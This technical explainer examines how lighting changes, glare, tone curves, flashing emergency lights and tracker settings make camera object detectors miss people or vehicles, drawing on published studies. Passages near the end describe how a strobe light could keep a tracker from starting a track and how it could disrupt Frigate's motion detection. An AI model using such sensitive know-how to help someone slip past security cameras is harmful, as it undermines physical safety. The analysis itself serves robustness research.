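An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 10,000 pixel values affect the walker's logit and that each has a sensitivity of 0.0002, positive for 5,100 of them and negative for 4,900. The walker's score is 0.57. No pixel value changes by more than five grey levels out of 255, which a person looking at the picture would barely notice:

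| Change | Values affected | Change in logit | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole area gets darker | 10,000 | −0.2 | 0.52 |
| A shadow covers one part, with 700 positive and 300 negative sensitivities | 1,000 | −0.4 | 0.47 |
| Every value moves in its own harmful direction | 10,000 | −10 | below 0.001 |

The shadow lowers the score twice as much as the general darkening, although it changes only a tenth of the pixels. In the last row, the approximation would stop being accurate well before −10, but the comparison shows why a pattern computed pixel by pixel can be much more harmful than dusk.

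Ordinary changes in light usually lie between the first two rows. When a lamp comes on at the side of the yard, it brightens the surfaces that face it and leaves the others dark. *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms* (2017) cites a proof by the computer scientist Belhumeur that lighting can change the image of an object in a fixed pose in as many independent ways as there are different directions its surface faces. A flat wall faces one way, so distant lamps can only make it brighter or darker, but a creased coat faces in thousands of directions, and some of the resulting patterns of light and shade are likely to line up with the sensitivities in a way that lowers the confidence score.

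If the sum is a good description, two changes of the same overall size could have very different effects. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of detectors that look for missing people in aerial pictures, added artificial smoke haze and dust haze to the same pictures. At the strongest setting, the two hazes left almost the same contrast (0.048 and 0.049 on the scale used), but YOLOv11 found 39 percent of the people in one and only 6 percent in the other. The loss of contrast can't explain this gap, but the pattern of the change may. *AegisBench* did not measure the sensitivities, so the result fits the first-order argument without proving it.

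For larger changes in light, the sensitivities also change, and the score can rise and then fall as a lamp gets brighter. Nothing in a standard network guarantees that a clearer signal will always raise the score. *veriFIRE* (2026), a study of an industrial wildfire detector, treats this as a property to verify: a stronger signal from the fire should not lower the confidence.

### What normalisation leaves in the picture

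Most networks rescale their inputs and intermediate results, so one might expect a change in brightness to cancel out. The usual formula is

$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the picture itself, a uniform change in brightness cancels out. Adding 30 to every pixel value raises $x$ and $\mu$ equally, so $\hat{x}$ does not change.

Deployed detectors generally normalise with fixed numbers instead. Batch normalisation, a standard layer in the YOLO family, calculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current batch of images during training, but uses averages stored from training once the detector is running. With a stored mean of 120 and a stored deviation of 60, an input of 150 becomes 0.5. If the scene darkens and the input drops by 30, the output becomes 0, so the darkening still affects the next layer.

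The algebra is certain, but it's unclear how much it matters in practice, because later layers can learn to rely on differences between neighbouring pixels, which a uniform shift doesn't alter. The explanation is only plausible until someone compares two detectors that are identical except that one has fixed numbers and the other doesn't, which is the only way to show how many missed detections the fixed numbers cause.

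Normalising each picture separately would also bring a new problem, because a bright light in one part of the frame would change the normalised values everywhere else. Suppose the pixels in a picture of a yard have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 30. A coat with a value of 90 then becomes 1.0, and a fence at 60 becomes 0. If a van's headlights fill a tenth of the frame with pixels at 255, the mean rises to about 80 and the standard deviation to about 65. The coat is now at 0.16 and the fence at −0.30. The difference between them has shrunk by more than half, although their original pixel values have not changed.

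An experiment confirms that this kind of normalisation isn't enough. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) used computer graphics to produce half a million pictures of objects lit by one to four lamps. They trained image classifiers, which name the object in a picture without drawing a box, and normalised each picture to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A search program then started from correctly classified pictures and made small changes to the position, direction, size and colour of the lamps. For ResNet18, a standard network, the program found lighting that caused a wrong answer in 42 percent of cases. The average lighting change was 6.5 percent of the possible range.

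### Tone curves and clipping

The same change in light doesn't change all pixel values equally, because cameras store brightness on a curve. Doubling the exposure doubles the light at every pixel, and this simple multiplication holds only before the camera applies its tone curve, as *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (2025) explains. The standard curve for ordinary pictures, sRGB, appears in *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025):

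$$v=\begin{cases}12.92\,y, & y\le 0.0031308\\ 1.055\,y^{1/2.4}-0.055, & y>0.0031308\end{cases}$$

Here $y$ is the light at the pixel and $v$ is the stored value, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The curve is steep for dark pixels and flatter for bright ones. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, it gives these values for four parts of the yard:

| Part of the scene | Light $y$ | Stored value | With half the light | With twice the light |
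|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall beside the lamp | 0.80 | 231 | 170 | 255 |
| Pale coat under the lamp | 0.50 | 188 | 137 | 255 |
| Dark coat at the fence | 0.02 | 39 | 25 | 56 |
| Deep shadow | 0.002 | 7 | 3 | 13 |

Halving the light lowers the pale coat by 51 levels and the dark coat by 14. A lamp that dims evenly therefore changes the picture unevenly, so the changes cancel less completely in the sum over pixels than they would if every pixel shifted by the same amount. Doubling the light saturates (clips) both the wall and the pale coat, which erases the edge between them.

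Real cameras use their own curves, often with different settings for different parts of the picture, and the choice of curve affects detection. *Dark-ISP* (2025) compared ways of processing raw sensor data for a detector in the dark. Replacing a fixed tone curve with one learned during training, with no other changes, raised mAP modestly, from 66.4 to 68.0.

Clipping has a clearer effect. In an example from *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a detector found a person in a picture with a wide range of brightness but missed the same person in the saturated version. When the saturation was stronger, it found no objects in the clipped picture.

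*Argos* (2026) tested how lighting affects a system for a related task, finding changes in a room between two visits. It simulated different lighting by multiplying the brightness of the pictures, bending the tone curve and clipping the result. Slight darkening or brightening made almost no difference to the system's performance, and extreme brightening reduced it most. Clipping would explain why brightening did more harm than darkening, but the experiment didn't separate it from the other two operations.

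### When a different box wins

Light can also change which of the overlapping boxes around a person survives non-maximum suppression. Gou and colleagues describe how SSD, a relative of the YOLO models, predicts several boxes at each grid cell from a small neighbourhood of features, so a change in one part of the picture affects some boxes more than others.

Suppose the detector proposes a full-length box for the walker with a score of 0.62 and a box around the upper 60 percent of the body with a score of 0.58. Their IoU is 0.6, above the limit of 0.5, so the detector deletes the shorter box, which has the lower score. Then a shadow falls across the walker's legs and lowers the logit of the full-length box by 0.3, reducing its score to 0.55. The shorter box now has the higher score, so the detector deletes the full-length one. The top score has dropped by only 0.04, but the remaining box is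 40 percent shorter, and a filter for size or proportions may reject it.

*Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) describes the same kind of outcome for a robot that looks for screws. After a small disturbance, the detector may still find the screw but place the box noticeably off target. The parked truck may be another case. Its IoU with the hand-drawn box fell from 0.67 to 0.36 between eight and nine o'clock, so the detection had already failed by the usual standard of 0.5 while the score was still 0.64. The detector may have kept a competing box, or the network may have drawn the same box less accurately. The deleted boxes would have shown which happened, but Tung and colleagues didn't report them.

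### Lighting that was rare in training

Training adjusts the network until it produces high logits for the people in the training pictures. It doesn't directly optimize the logits for people in lighting that those pictures don't contain, so those logits may be low or erratic.

COCO, the photo collection used to train most ready-made detectors, contains few dimly lit scenes. Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019), in *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision*, recovered the camera settings for almost 60 percent of its photographs. They used these settings to estimate the light in each scene, assuming the picture was properly exposed. About 61 percent of the training pictures showed scenes with more than 5,000 lux, and only 12 percent showed scenes with up to about 320 lux. The ten lux under the yard's lamp is near the bottom of that lower range.

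Tsotsos and colleagues then sorted COCO test pictures by exposure time and sensor sensitivity and ran four detectors on them. Accuracy was close to the published figures for common settings but varied widely for rare ones. All four detectors had learned from the same pictures and showed a similar pattern, which suggests that the training data contributed to it. But some of the rare groups contained few pictures, and the objects in them differed, so Tsotsos and colleagues didn't attribute all of the variation to the camera settings.

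Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, isolated the effect of training much better. Xu trained the same small YOLO model on five sets of 40,000 American street pictures and tested each version on the same kind of night pictures:

| Night pictures in training | Day pictures in training | mAP at night, IoU of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 31.8 |
| 5,000 | 35,000 | 41.9 |
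| 10,000 | 30,000 | 43.4 |
| 15,000 | 25,000 | 44.1 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 45.5 |

The test pictures contained the same information in every row, so noise and lost detail can't explain the gap of almost 14 points between the first and last rows. The first 5,000 night pictures closed about three quarters of that gap. Xu reported mAP, not confidence scores, so the experiment shows that training matters for detection at night but not how far individual scores moved.

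Newer YOLO models also do badly at night if they weren't trained on night images. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them on another driving dataset. At night, mAP fell by 50 to 63 percent. That figure overstates the loss for common objects, because the night set's 22 trucks count as much as its 2,000 cars. For YOLO11m, the newest of the five, average precision fell by 35 percent for people and 22 percent for cars. Its mAP didn't fall at all in fog, so the change of dataset probably wasn't the main cause of the loss at night. The night result still combines the effects of unfamiliar lighting and of detail lost in the dark.

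The effect of light in training pictures can also depend on what else is in them. *The Power of Light* (2026) trained detectors for industrial parts on computer-generated pictures. When these pictures combined weak light with a cluttered factory background, the detector later found 11.3 percent of the parts from one camera position. With the same background and camera position, it found 72.5 percent after training with medium light and 78.5 percent after training with strong light. Neither weak light nor clutter alone caused such a low result.

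Developers often try to fill such gaps by changing the brightness of existing training pictures. *Performance of YOLOv7 in Kitchen Safety While Handling Knife* (2025) varied it at random by up to 15 percent of the full range, or 38 grey levels. Halving the light on the pale coat in the yard changes its stored value by more than that. Digital changes also don't reproduce all the effects of a real lamp and camera. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) used a camera to photograph 2,000 pictures on a screen, with the room lights on and off. The set-up included 27 combinations of sensitivity, shutter time and aperture, according to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025). The photographs varied in ways that the usual digital changes don't cover, and choosing better camera settings could improve a classifier's accuracy considerably.

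Rare lighting can't be the whole explanation. Madan and colleagues drew the lamps' positions, sizes and colours evenly from the full range, so no kind of light was rare in training. ResNet18 still misclassified a quarter of new pictures from the same range, and the researchers found no type of lighting where the errors clustered. Their search found harmful changes for every network they tried, in 25 percent of cases for the most resistant network and 65 percent for the least. They attribute the errors to many pictures lying so close to a boundary between two classes that a small change in the right direction can push them across it. The experiment used plain objects without texture or background, and it varied colour together with the lamps' position and size, so it doesn't show how much colour matters on its own.

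Comparisons between day and night on fixed cameras need care. In a hand-labelled sample from the public cameras, Tung and colleagues' detector found 60 percent of people by day and 6 percent at night, counting only detections with a confidence score of at least 0.3. In contrast, *ShadowWolf* (2025), a study of wildlife cameras, found that its detectors did worse by day than overall. By day, the people labelling the pictures could see distant wolves that the detectors often missed. At night, the camera's infrared lamp reached only about 15 metres, so the labellers couldn't see the distant wolves either, and those wolves didn't count as misses. A security camera with the same kind of lamp could appear to do better at night for the same reason, even if it failed to detect a person 20 metres away.

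### Whether 0.8 means the same at night

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so about 80 percent of boxes with a score of 0.8 should be correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar conditions, warns that detectors often lose calibration when conditions change. Scores can become too high or too low, and the error can differ between classes, object sizes and parts of the picture.

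The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the boxes into groups by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its boxes that are correct:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

$|B_m|$ is the number of boxes in group $m$, and $N$ is the total. A perfectly calibrated detector has an error of zero. Mahin and colleagues calculated it for their five detectors, none of which had trained on night pictures:

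| Detector | Clear day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.579 |

For Faster R-CNN and DETR, scores were unreliable by day and more so at night. The YOLO models appear well calibrated, but calibration error averages over all boxes, so it can hide errors in the high scores that matter for alarms. Suppose a detector produces 950 boxes with scores around 0.02, of which 2 percent are correct, and 50 boxes with scores around 0.8, of which only 60 percent are correct. Those 50 boxes are 5 percent of the total and their scores are 0.20 too high, so the calibration error is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, which looks excellent. The table therefore doesn't prove that a score of 0.8 means the same by day and by night, even for YOLO.

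A well-calibrated detector can still miss people, because calibration is measured only on the boxes it produces. YOLO11m's precision for people was 0.75 by day and 0.74 at night, so a box was about equally likely to be correct in both, but its recall fell from 0.55 to 0.36.

A lower score in bad light can be correct. If a dark shape by the fence could be a person or a bush, 0.45 may be more accurate than 0.57. But if the shape is a person, the detector misses them because the threshold stayed at 0.5. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that two earlier studies set their thresholds on pictures similar to the training data and kept them for unfamiliar conditions, where such a threshold doesn't guarantee any particular rate of missed objects. In one of the two studies, correcting the scores improved calibration in fog, but the detector still placed its boxes less accurately.

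### Why most small changes seem harmless

Much of the evidence suggests that detections stay stable when the light changes. *ILLRAW* (2026), a detection method for raw sensor data, reached an average precision of 88.7 at normal exposure and 88.5 on overexposed pictures. *HOTSPOT-YOLO* (2025) detects faults in thermal pictures of solar panels, and its score for one fault fell from 0.74 to 0.73 after a 40 percent cut in brightness and contrast. The YOLO model in *IRIS* (2024), a finger ring with a camera, began to fail only at around one lux. When Feldman and colleagues filmed a car from daylight into darkness, the scores of four detectors stayed high as long as the car's emergency lights were off.

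These results are compatible with sudden losses, because an average can change little even when objects near the threshold fall below it. Suppose that 100 people cross the yard, and that 85 of them score 0.95, ten score 0.57 and five score 0.30. If the light lowers every logit by 0.5, the average score falls only from 0.88 to 0.84. With a threshold of 0.5, however, the number of people detected drops from 95 to 85, because the detector now misses the ten who scored 0.57. In the thermal pictures, converting the picture to greyscale lowered the same fault's score from 0.74 to 0.68. The same change in the logit would lower a score of 0.57 to just under 0.50.

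Smooth averages also hide differences between pictures. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), the mAP of four recent detectors fell steadily as the pictures got worse. *CrowdCC* (2026) found a similarly steady decline for programs that count people in crowds, but warns that the average trend doesn't hold for every picture or model.

What counts as a small change also depends on the test. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured the strength of the standard artificial disturbances, which usually come in five levels. The mildest brightening changes a pixel value by roughly 21 grey levels in one common set and by about 9 in another. Detectors may stay fairly stable across all five levels of a disturbance and then get much worse just beyond them, a drop that a test ending at level five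 would miss.

People who score near the threshold tend to be far away, partly hidden or dressed in colours close to the background, which also describes someone trying not to be noticed. A street photograph in *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) shows how many there can be in an ordinary scene. With a threshold of 0.8, a YOLO model missed two people in the middle of the road, two more on the pavement and several cars behind them, all of which it found with a threshold of 0.5. A slight change in the light could make the model miss any of these people who scored just above 0.5, even at the lower threshold.

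## What happens over many frames: flashing lights, flicker and trackers

A security camera takes several pictures a second, so it may not matter if the detector misses a person in one of them. If it finds the same person a fifth of a second later, the tracker can join that detection to the one before the miss, and the alarm goes off only slightly late. Misses are dangerous when they come in long runs or keep recurring, because they can stop a track from starting or break an existing one.

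### Flicker in ordinary scenes

Detectors can lose and regain objects even in steady light. In a second experiment, Tung and colleagues took pictures one second apart from three public cameras and compared the detector's counts with manual counts. In a New York alley with two cars, the detector occasionally reported only one. At a café, its count varied between zero, one and two people while one person stayed in view for about 12 seconds. The whole study covered more than five million pictures from 140 cameras, but this experiment used only 180 pictures and a YOLO model from 2018, so it doesn't show how common such losses are with current models.

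*ALBIREO* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026) uses "detector flicker" to mean a brief miss of an object that stays visible. It lists partial occlusion, motion blur and changes in lighting or apparent size as causes. An ordinary detector scores each frame separately, so an object's score can drop from 0.52 to 0.48 a moment later.

*Following the Flow* (2026), a study of small objects filmed with sensors that record changes in brightness instead of whole pictures, measures the longest run of consecutive misses as a fraction of the time the object is present. Recall doesn't show whether misses are scattered or consecutive. Suppose a person is in view of the yard camera for 50 frames. One detector misses every fifth frame, and another misses ten frames in a row but no others. Both have a recall of 0.80, but the longest gap is 0.02 of the person's time in view for the first and 0.20 for the second.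 At five frames a second, the longer gap lasts two seconds, which is enough time to walk past the shed.

### Emergency lights and the confidence score

Flashing lights can make a detector lose an object at regular intervals. Feldman and colleagues mounted emergency lights on parked cars and filmed the cars with seven driver-assistance cameras: one in a Tesla Model 3, one from an unnamed manufacturer, and five dashcams. They ran the recordings through four common detectors, all trained on COCO (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN).

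The Tesla camera filmed a white Honda Civic for 30 seconds, with the lights off for the first half and on for the second half. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores from YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN fluctuated, at times falling below 0.4. The other cameras and a smartphone gave similar results.

The fall from 0.98 to 0.03 in one pair of frames came from SSD. Converted to logits, it is

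$$\ln\frac{0.98}{0.02}-\ln\frac{0.03}{0.97}\approx 3.89+3.48\approx 7.4.$$

This fall of 7.4 is about 15 times the drop of 0.5 in the earlier dusk example. It can remove even confident detections, because an object would stay above a threshold of 0.25 only if its original score had been at least 0.998. SSD scores all classes together, so the 7.4 combines changes in several logits. Feldman and colleagues picked the second frame because the detector had almost lost the car in it, so the pair is an extreme case.

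When each detector's confidence over time was split into its frequencies, all four detectors showed a peak at about 1.3 hertz (cycles per second) with the lights on and none with them off. A light sensor pointed at the emergency lights in a laboratory recorded a peak at the same frequency. Faster R-CNN's scores also had this peak for white, silver, yellow and red cars. Together these results are strong evidence that the flashing drove the changes in the scores.

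The effect depended on the lights. Feldman and colleagues used a blue set and a blue-red set, each with seven flash patterns. With the blue set, Faster R-CNN gave the car a score of at least 0.9 in about 90 percent of frames. With the blue-red set, a fifth of its scores were below 0.4. Red light may not explain the difference, because in a separate test blue, yellow and red lights all caused large swings. The two sets may also differ in brightness or timing, and the comparison didn't separate these from colour.

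Flashing lights had a larger effect in the dark. Feldman and colleagues filmed a grey Ford Fiesta ten times at 15-minute intervals as daylight faded. With the emergency lights on, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in the brightest recording and 0.59 at 0 lux. (Their meter read 160,000 lux at the start, which is more than the midday sun normally gives, so that figure is doubtful.) Scores stayed high in the dark with the lights off, so only the combination of darkness and flashing caused large swings. This is consistent with veiling glare, because the same stray light reduces contrast less in a bright scene.

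Further tests in the dark, all with a smartphone and Faster R-CNN, varied one factor at a time:

| Factor | Range | Effect with the lights flashing |
|---|---|---|
| Shutter time | 1/500 to 1/30 second | Longer exposures gave larger swings |
| Sensor sensitivity (ISO) | 300 to 3,200 | Higher sensitivity gave smaller swings |
| Frame rate | 24 to 120 frames a second | No change |
| Distance | 3 to 30 metres | Average score was highest at 10 metres |

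Longer exposure and higher sensitivity both brighten a picture, but they had opposite effects, so overall brightness can't explain both. The distance result is simpler to explain, because at 3 metres the lights saturated much of the picture, and at 30 metres their glare covered the small image of the car. A faster camera doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because it records more bad frames in each flash cycle as well as more good ones.

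None of these tests used a carmaker's own detector, so they don't explain why Teslas hit emergency vehicles. The dashcams served only as cameras, according to *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*, a WIRED article reprinted by the researchers' university, Ben-Gurion. Ben Nassi, one of the researchers, said in the article that he didn't know whether the weakness still existed in Teslas. The US road safety agency NHTSA told WIRED that some driver-assistance systems had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights. But its investigation of the Tesla crashes led to a recall because the system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Many carmakers combine cameras with radar or lidar.

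A security camera may well run one of the freely available detectors from the study, and it often has no second sensor. But Feldman and colleagues measured the detectors' confidence in identifying cars that carried the lights themselves. The effect could be larger or smaller for a person who walks past a flashing lamp in a yard.

### Misses that share a cause

More frames help most when each miss has its own cause. Suppose the detector misses a person in 30 percent of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is $0.3^5$, or about 0.2 percent. If they all happen while a van's headlights point at the camera, the chance that the detector misses the person in all five frames of a given stretch is close to 30 percent.

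The same difference limits what averaging can do. Let the scores in $n$ frames have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and let any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, which is 0 for independent scores and 1 for scores that always move together. The variance of the average is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

If single-frame scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, the average of ten independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.06. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, that figure is 0.15, and adding more frames can't bring it below 0.14. Averaging also can't correct a bias, so if glare has lowered every score from 0.8 to 0.3, the average over a thousand frames is still 0.3.

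A flashing light is a special case because good frames recur in every cycle. If a detector scores a person at 0.95 for half of each cycle and 0.10 for the other half, the average over many cycles is about 0.53, but the highest score in each cycle is 0.95. A rule that requires a few good frames therefore works better here than one that averages the scores. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026), a study of how to warn drivers of approaching ambulances and police cars, uses this idea. In some tests its detector found the blue light only intermittently, but a few valid frames within an interval would be enough for the warning.

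In a security system, such a rule can increase false alarms. Suppose the detector produces a false "person" box in 1 percent of frames, independently each time. Over 25 frames, a rule that requires one hit would give a false alarm 22 percent of the time, while a rule that requires three hits would give one 0.2 percent of the time. But false boxes in different frames can also share a cause. At night, Tung and colleagues' detector mistook street lamps for car headlights. Because a lamp doesn't move, the same false box can appear in frame after frame and trigger an alarm however many hits the rule requires.

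### How trackers bridge gaps

Most trackers predict where each object will appear in the next frame, then try to match it to a detected box near that place. They usually make the prediction with a Kalman filter, which estimates the object's position, size and speed, and how uncertain those estimates are. A matching box corrects the estimates and reduces the uncertainty, which grows with each frame that has no match.

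Many trackers consider only boxes above the detection threshold. *ByteTrack* (2021) also uses the weaker ones. It first matches the confident boxes to existing tracks, then compares the leftover tracks with the low-score boxes. If a person's score drops from 0.8 to 0.3 but the box is where the tracker predicted, the track continues. A box scoring 0.3 elsewhere in the yard matches no track, so the tracker deletes it as background. In the paper's tests, adding this step to nine other trackers raised IDF1, a standard measure of how well trackers preserve identities, by 1 to 10 points.

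*COVTrack++* (Qian, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a tracker for hundreds of kinds of object, goes further by raising the score of a weak box that matches a confidently tracked object from the previous frame. The recovered box can then support the box in the next frame. This and another addition raised the system's overall tracking score for unfamiliar kinds of object from 34.3 to 35.4 percent. Both methods need a weak box, and at a score of 0.03, as in the SSD example, the right box may be hard to tell from the many background boxes with similar scores.

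When there is no usable box, a persistence rule sets how long the tracker keeps the object. At 1.3 hertz, a flash cycle lasts 0.77 seconds, or 23 frames at 30 frames a second. If the light hides the object for half of each cycle, the gap is about 0.38 seconds, or 11 to 12 frames. Default settings vary widely, and not all of them cover this gap. *ByteTrackV2* (2023) keeps a lost track for 30 frames. Frigate's *Full Reference Config*, the list of settings for the open-source recorder, gives 25 frames, or five seconds at the default rate of five frames a second. Intel's *How to Configure the Tracker*, a guide to tracking software for camera networks, gives limits of 0.8 seconds for moving objects and 1.6 seconds for still ones. Taherin and colleagues' method fills in a missing box for at most two frames.

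| Rule | Default limit | Time | Covers a gap of 0.38 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taherin and colleagues, at 30 frames a second | 2 frames | 0.07 s | No |
| Taherin and colleagues, at 5 frames a second | 2 frames | 0.4 s | Barely |
| Intel, moving object | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 s | Yes |
| *ByteTrackV2*, at 30 frames a second | 30 frames | 1.0 s | Yes |
| Frigate, at 5 frames a second | 25 frames | 5 s | Yes |

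A limit set in frames can mislead because, as the first two rows show, the same rule covers six times as much time on a slow camera as on a fast one. Intel sets its limits in seconds for this reason, and Taherin and colleagues advise treating their two frames as a short time limit. The 0.38-second figure isn't universal either, since it assumes one flash pattern and an equal split between good and bad frames.

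When Feldman and colleagues added OC-SORT, DeepSORT and ByteTrack to Faster R-CNN, the confidence scores swung just as they had without a tracker, even though by this arithmetic several common trackers should be able to follow an object through the flashes. This is probably because a tracker can keep an object's identity without reporting a box in every frame. In the usual design, as Taherin and colleagues describe it, the tracker keeps the identity through a short gap in detections and reattaches it when a matching box appears.

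Feldman and colleagues compared confidence scores and didn't report whether the trackers kept each object's identity. They also tested the trackers on only one 60-second dashcam recording, made with the milder blue lights. Their result matters for a car that has to brake within a fraction of a second, because a missing box at the wrong moment is a failure. The yard's alarm rule can tolerate some missing boxes, because the software can still register a crossing if the person vanishes before the line and reappears beyond it with the same identity.

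### Starting a track is harder than keeping one

Persistence rules protect only objects that already have a track. By default, Frigate starts a track only after two consecutive detections at five frames a second. Intel's software waits one second before it publishes a new object.

Suppose a strobe light by the gate leaves a newcomer detectable in only one of every three frames. The detector never gets two hits in a row, so no track starts and the generous 25-frame limit never applies. The median rule in Frigate's *object filters* would also reject the newcomer. With scores of 0.9, 0 and 0 repeating, the median never exceeds 0.45, far below the example threshold of 0.85. If the track had begun before the strobe came on, the gaps would be only two frames long, and the tracker could easily bridge them. A flashing light would therefore help an intruder most if it were already on when they entered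 the picture.

A looser rule for starting tracks would pick up more new objects, but it would also start more tracks from false boxes, such as those that insects, rain or shadows can cause.

Flashes can also interfere before the detector runs. Frigate relies on motion detection to decide when to run object detection, and it recalibrates the motion detection when most of the picture changes at once, as happens during lightning. A strobe that lights the whole yard might trigger this recalibration repeatedly. According to Frigate's documentation, lowering the threshold for recalibration makes the software more likely to ignore large movements, such as a person walking up to a doorbell camera. The documentation doesn't give measurements of how often this causes Frigate to miss a person.

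### Filling in the missing boxes

When the detector fails, a tracker can also report its predicted box, which Taherin and colleagues call a rescue. Their system does this only for an established object whose last real match scored at least 0.5, and for no more than two consecutive frames. A predicted box doesn't count as a new measurement, so the tracker's uncertainty keeps growing until the detector finds the object again or the system stops tracking it.

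The system's main purpose is to save energy by running the detector less often. Taherin and colleagues tested it on 200 dashcam clips at five frames a second, mainly with YOLO26x, the largest YOLO26 model. Average precision was 0.572 to 0.578 for the versions without rescue, 0.617 for the full system, and 0.609 for the plain detector run on every frame. Most of the gain from rescue therefore made up for accuracy that the versions without it had lost, and the full system outperformed the plain detector by 0.008.

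The system rescued at least one object in 61 percent of the frames on which it ran the detector. This figure doesn't measure how often the detector flickered, because an object that has gone behind a truck also lacks a match, and any one of the many objects on a busy street can trigger a rescue.

Letting rescues last up to five or eight frames lowered accuracy in preliminary tests, because boxes stayed on the screen after they had stopped matching the objects. At five frames a second, eight frames last 1.6 seconds, in which a walking person covers about two metres. A longer limit might do less harm on a fixed camera than in a moving car, since only the person moves, but Taherin and colleagues tested only dashcam footage. A rescued box also contains no new evidence of where the person is, so if the person turned back behind the glare, the software would keep moving the box in the old direction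 and might report a line crossing that never happened.

### Disagreement between frames as a warning

Flicker can also be a sign that something is wrong. *PTC-IoU* (Geng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses it to judge a detector's output without knowing the right answer. In this set-up, a small computer near the camera runs a lightweight detector and sends doubtful frames to a stronger model on a server.

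Their method matches the boxes in two successive frames and calculates how much of the confidence persists:

$$\text{Det}_t=\frac{C_t}{S_{t-1}+S_t-C_t}.$$

$S_{t-1}$ and $S_t$ are the total confidence in the previous and current frames. $C_t$ is the shared confidence, which is the sum of the lower score from each matched pair. Suppose two cars score 0.9 and 0.8 in one frame, and the detector finds only the first in the next frame, with a score of 0.7. The totals are 1.7 and 0.7, the shared confidence is 0.7, and the result is 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41. Two other values measure whether each box has one clear counterpart in the previous frame and whether its movement is plausible. The quality score is the product of all three values, with adjustable weights.

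The method is fast because it works on boxes instead of pictures. It added 2.2 milliseconds per frame, compared with at least 10.3 for two neural networks that do the same job. Geng and colleagues then replaced the light detector's output with the stronger model's in 30 percent of frames:

| Footage | Light detector only | 30% of frames, chosen at random | 30% of frames, chosen by the quality score |
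|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside vehicles | 0.636 | 0.670 | 0.680 |
| Vehicles from the air | 0.119 | 0.184 | 0.214 |
| Pedestrians | 0.254 | 0.290 | 0.313 |

The figures are average precision at an IoU of at least 0.7. More than half of each improvement came from using the stronger model, and the rest came from choosing the frames well.

The method has a serious gap for a camera facing a lamp. If neither of two successive frames contains a box, the quality score is a perfect 1, even if glare has hidden the only person in a yard for a full minute. Geng and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that persistent errors can also score highly. With a light that flashes at 1.3 hertz, the score drops to zero only when the person disappears and when the person returns. At 30 frames a second, that is two of the 23 frames in each flash cycle. A system that counted these drops might still detect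 their regular rhythm and alert an operator, but Geng and colleagues didn't test this, and steady glare would produce no rhythm.

### Training the detector for flashing lights

Since trackers didn't steady the scores, Feldman and colleagues tried to improve the detector's output directly. Their remedy, Caracetamol, processes each frame in two branches. One passes the frame through a network that removes the effects of the flashing light, and then through a copy of the detector with extra training. The other runs the original detector on the unaltered frame, so that no existing detection gets lost. Caracetamol then combines the boxes from both branches.

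They had few night pictures of emergency lights for the extra training, so they added artificial ones to about 27,500 night pictures from the BDD100K driving collection. In one version, a program put red or blue lights at random places in the picture, to imitate an attacker who might hang a lamp in a tree or leave it on the ground. For testing, they used real videos of emergency vehicles from YouTube. These are the results for the first branch, with the detectors trained on the randomly placed lights:

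| Detector | Average confidence | Lowest confidence | Share above 0.5 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, original | 0.50 | 0.18 | 51% | 24% |
| YOLOv3, with remedy | 0.71 | 0.59 | 100% | 7% |
| Faster R-CNN, original | 0.63 | 0.21 | 71% | 28% |
| Faster R-CNN, with remedy | 0.81 | 0.45 | 95% | 61% |
| SSD, original | 0.49 | 0.20 | 47% | 23% |
| SSD, with remedy | 0.56 | 0.23 | 56% | 21% |

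For YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together, average confidence rose by about 0.20, the lowest confidence rose by 0.33, and the range between highest and lowest shrank by 0.33. General flare-removal programs did less well, with average confidence below 0.6 in every test. SSD improved only slightly, and its range grew from 0.65 to 0.70.

Whether the remedy helps depends on the threshold. With YOLOv3 and a threshold of 0.5, the share of detections that survived roughly doubled. At a threshold of 0.8, it fell from 24 to 7 percent, because the remedy compressed the scores into the range 0.59 to 0.82. The second branch should limit this loss by keeping the original detector's boxes. An operator who installed only the retrained model would have to lower the threshold to benefit.

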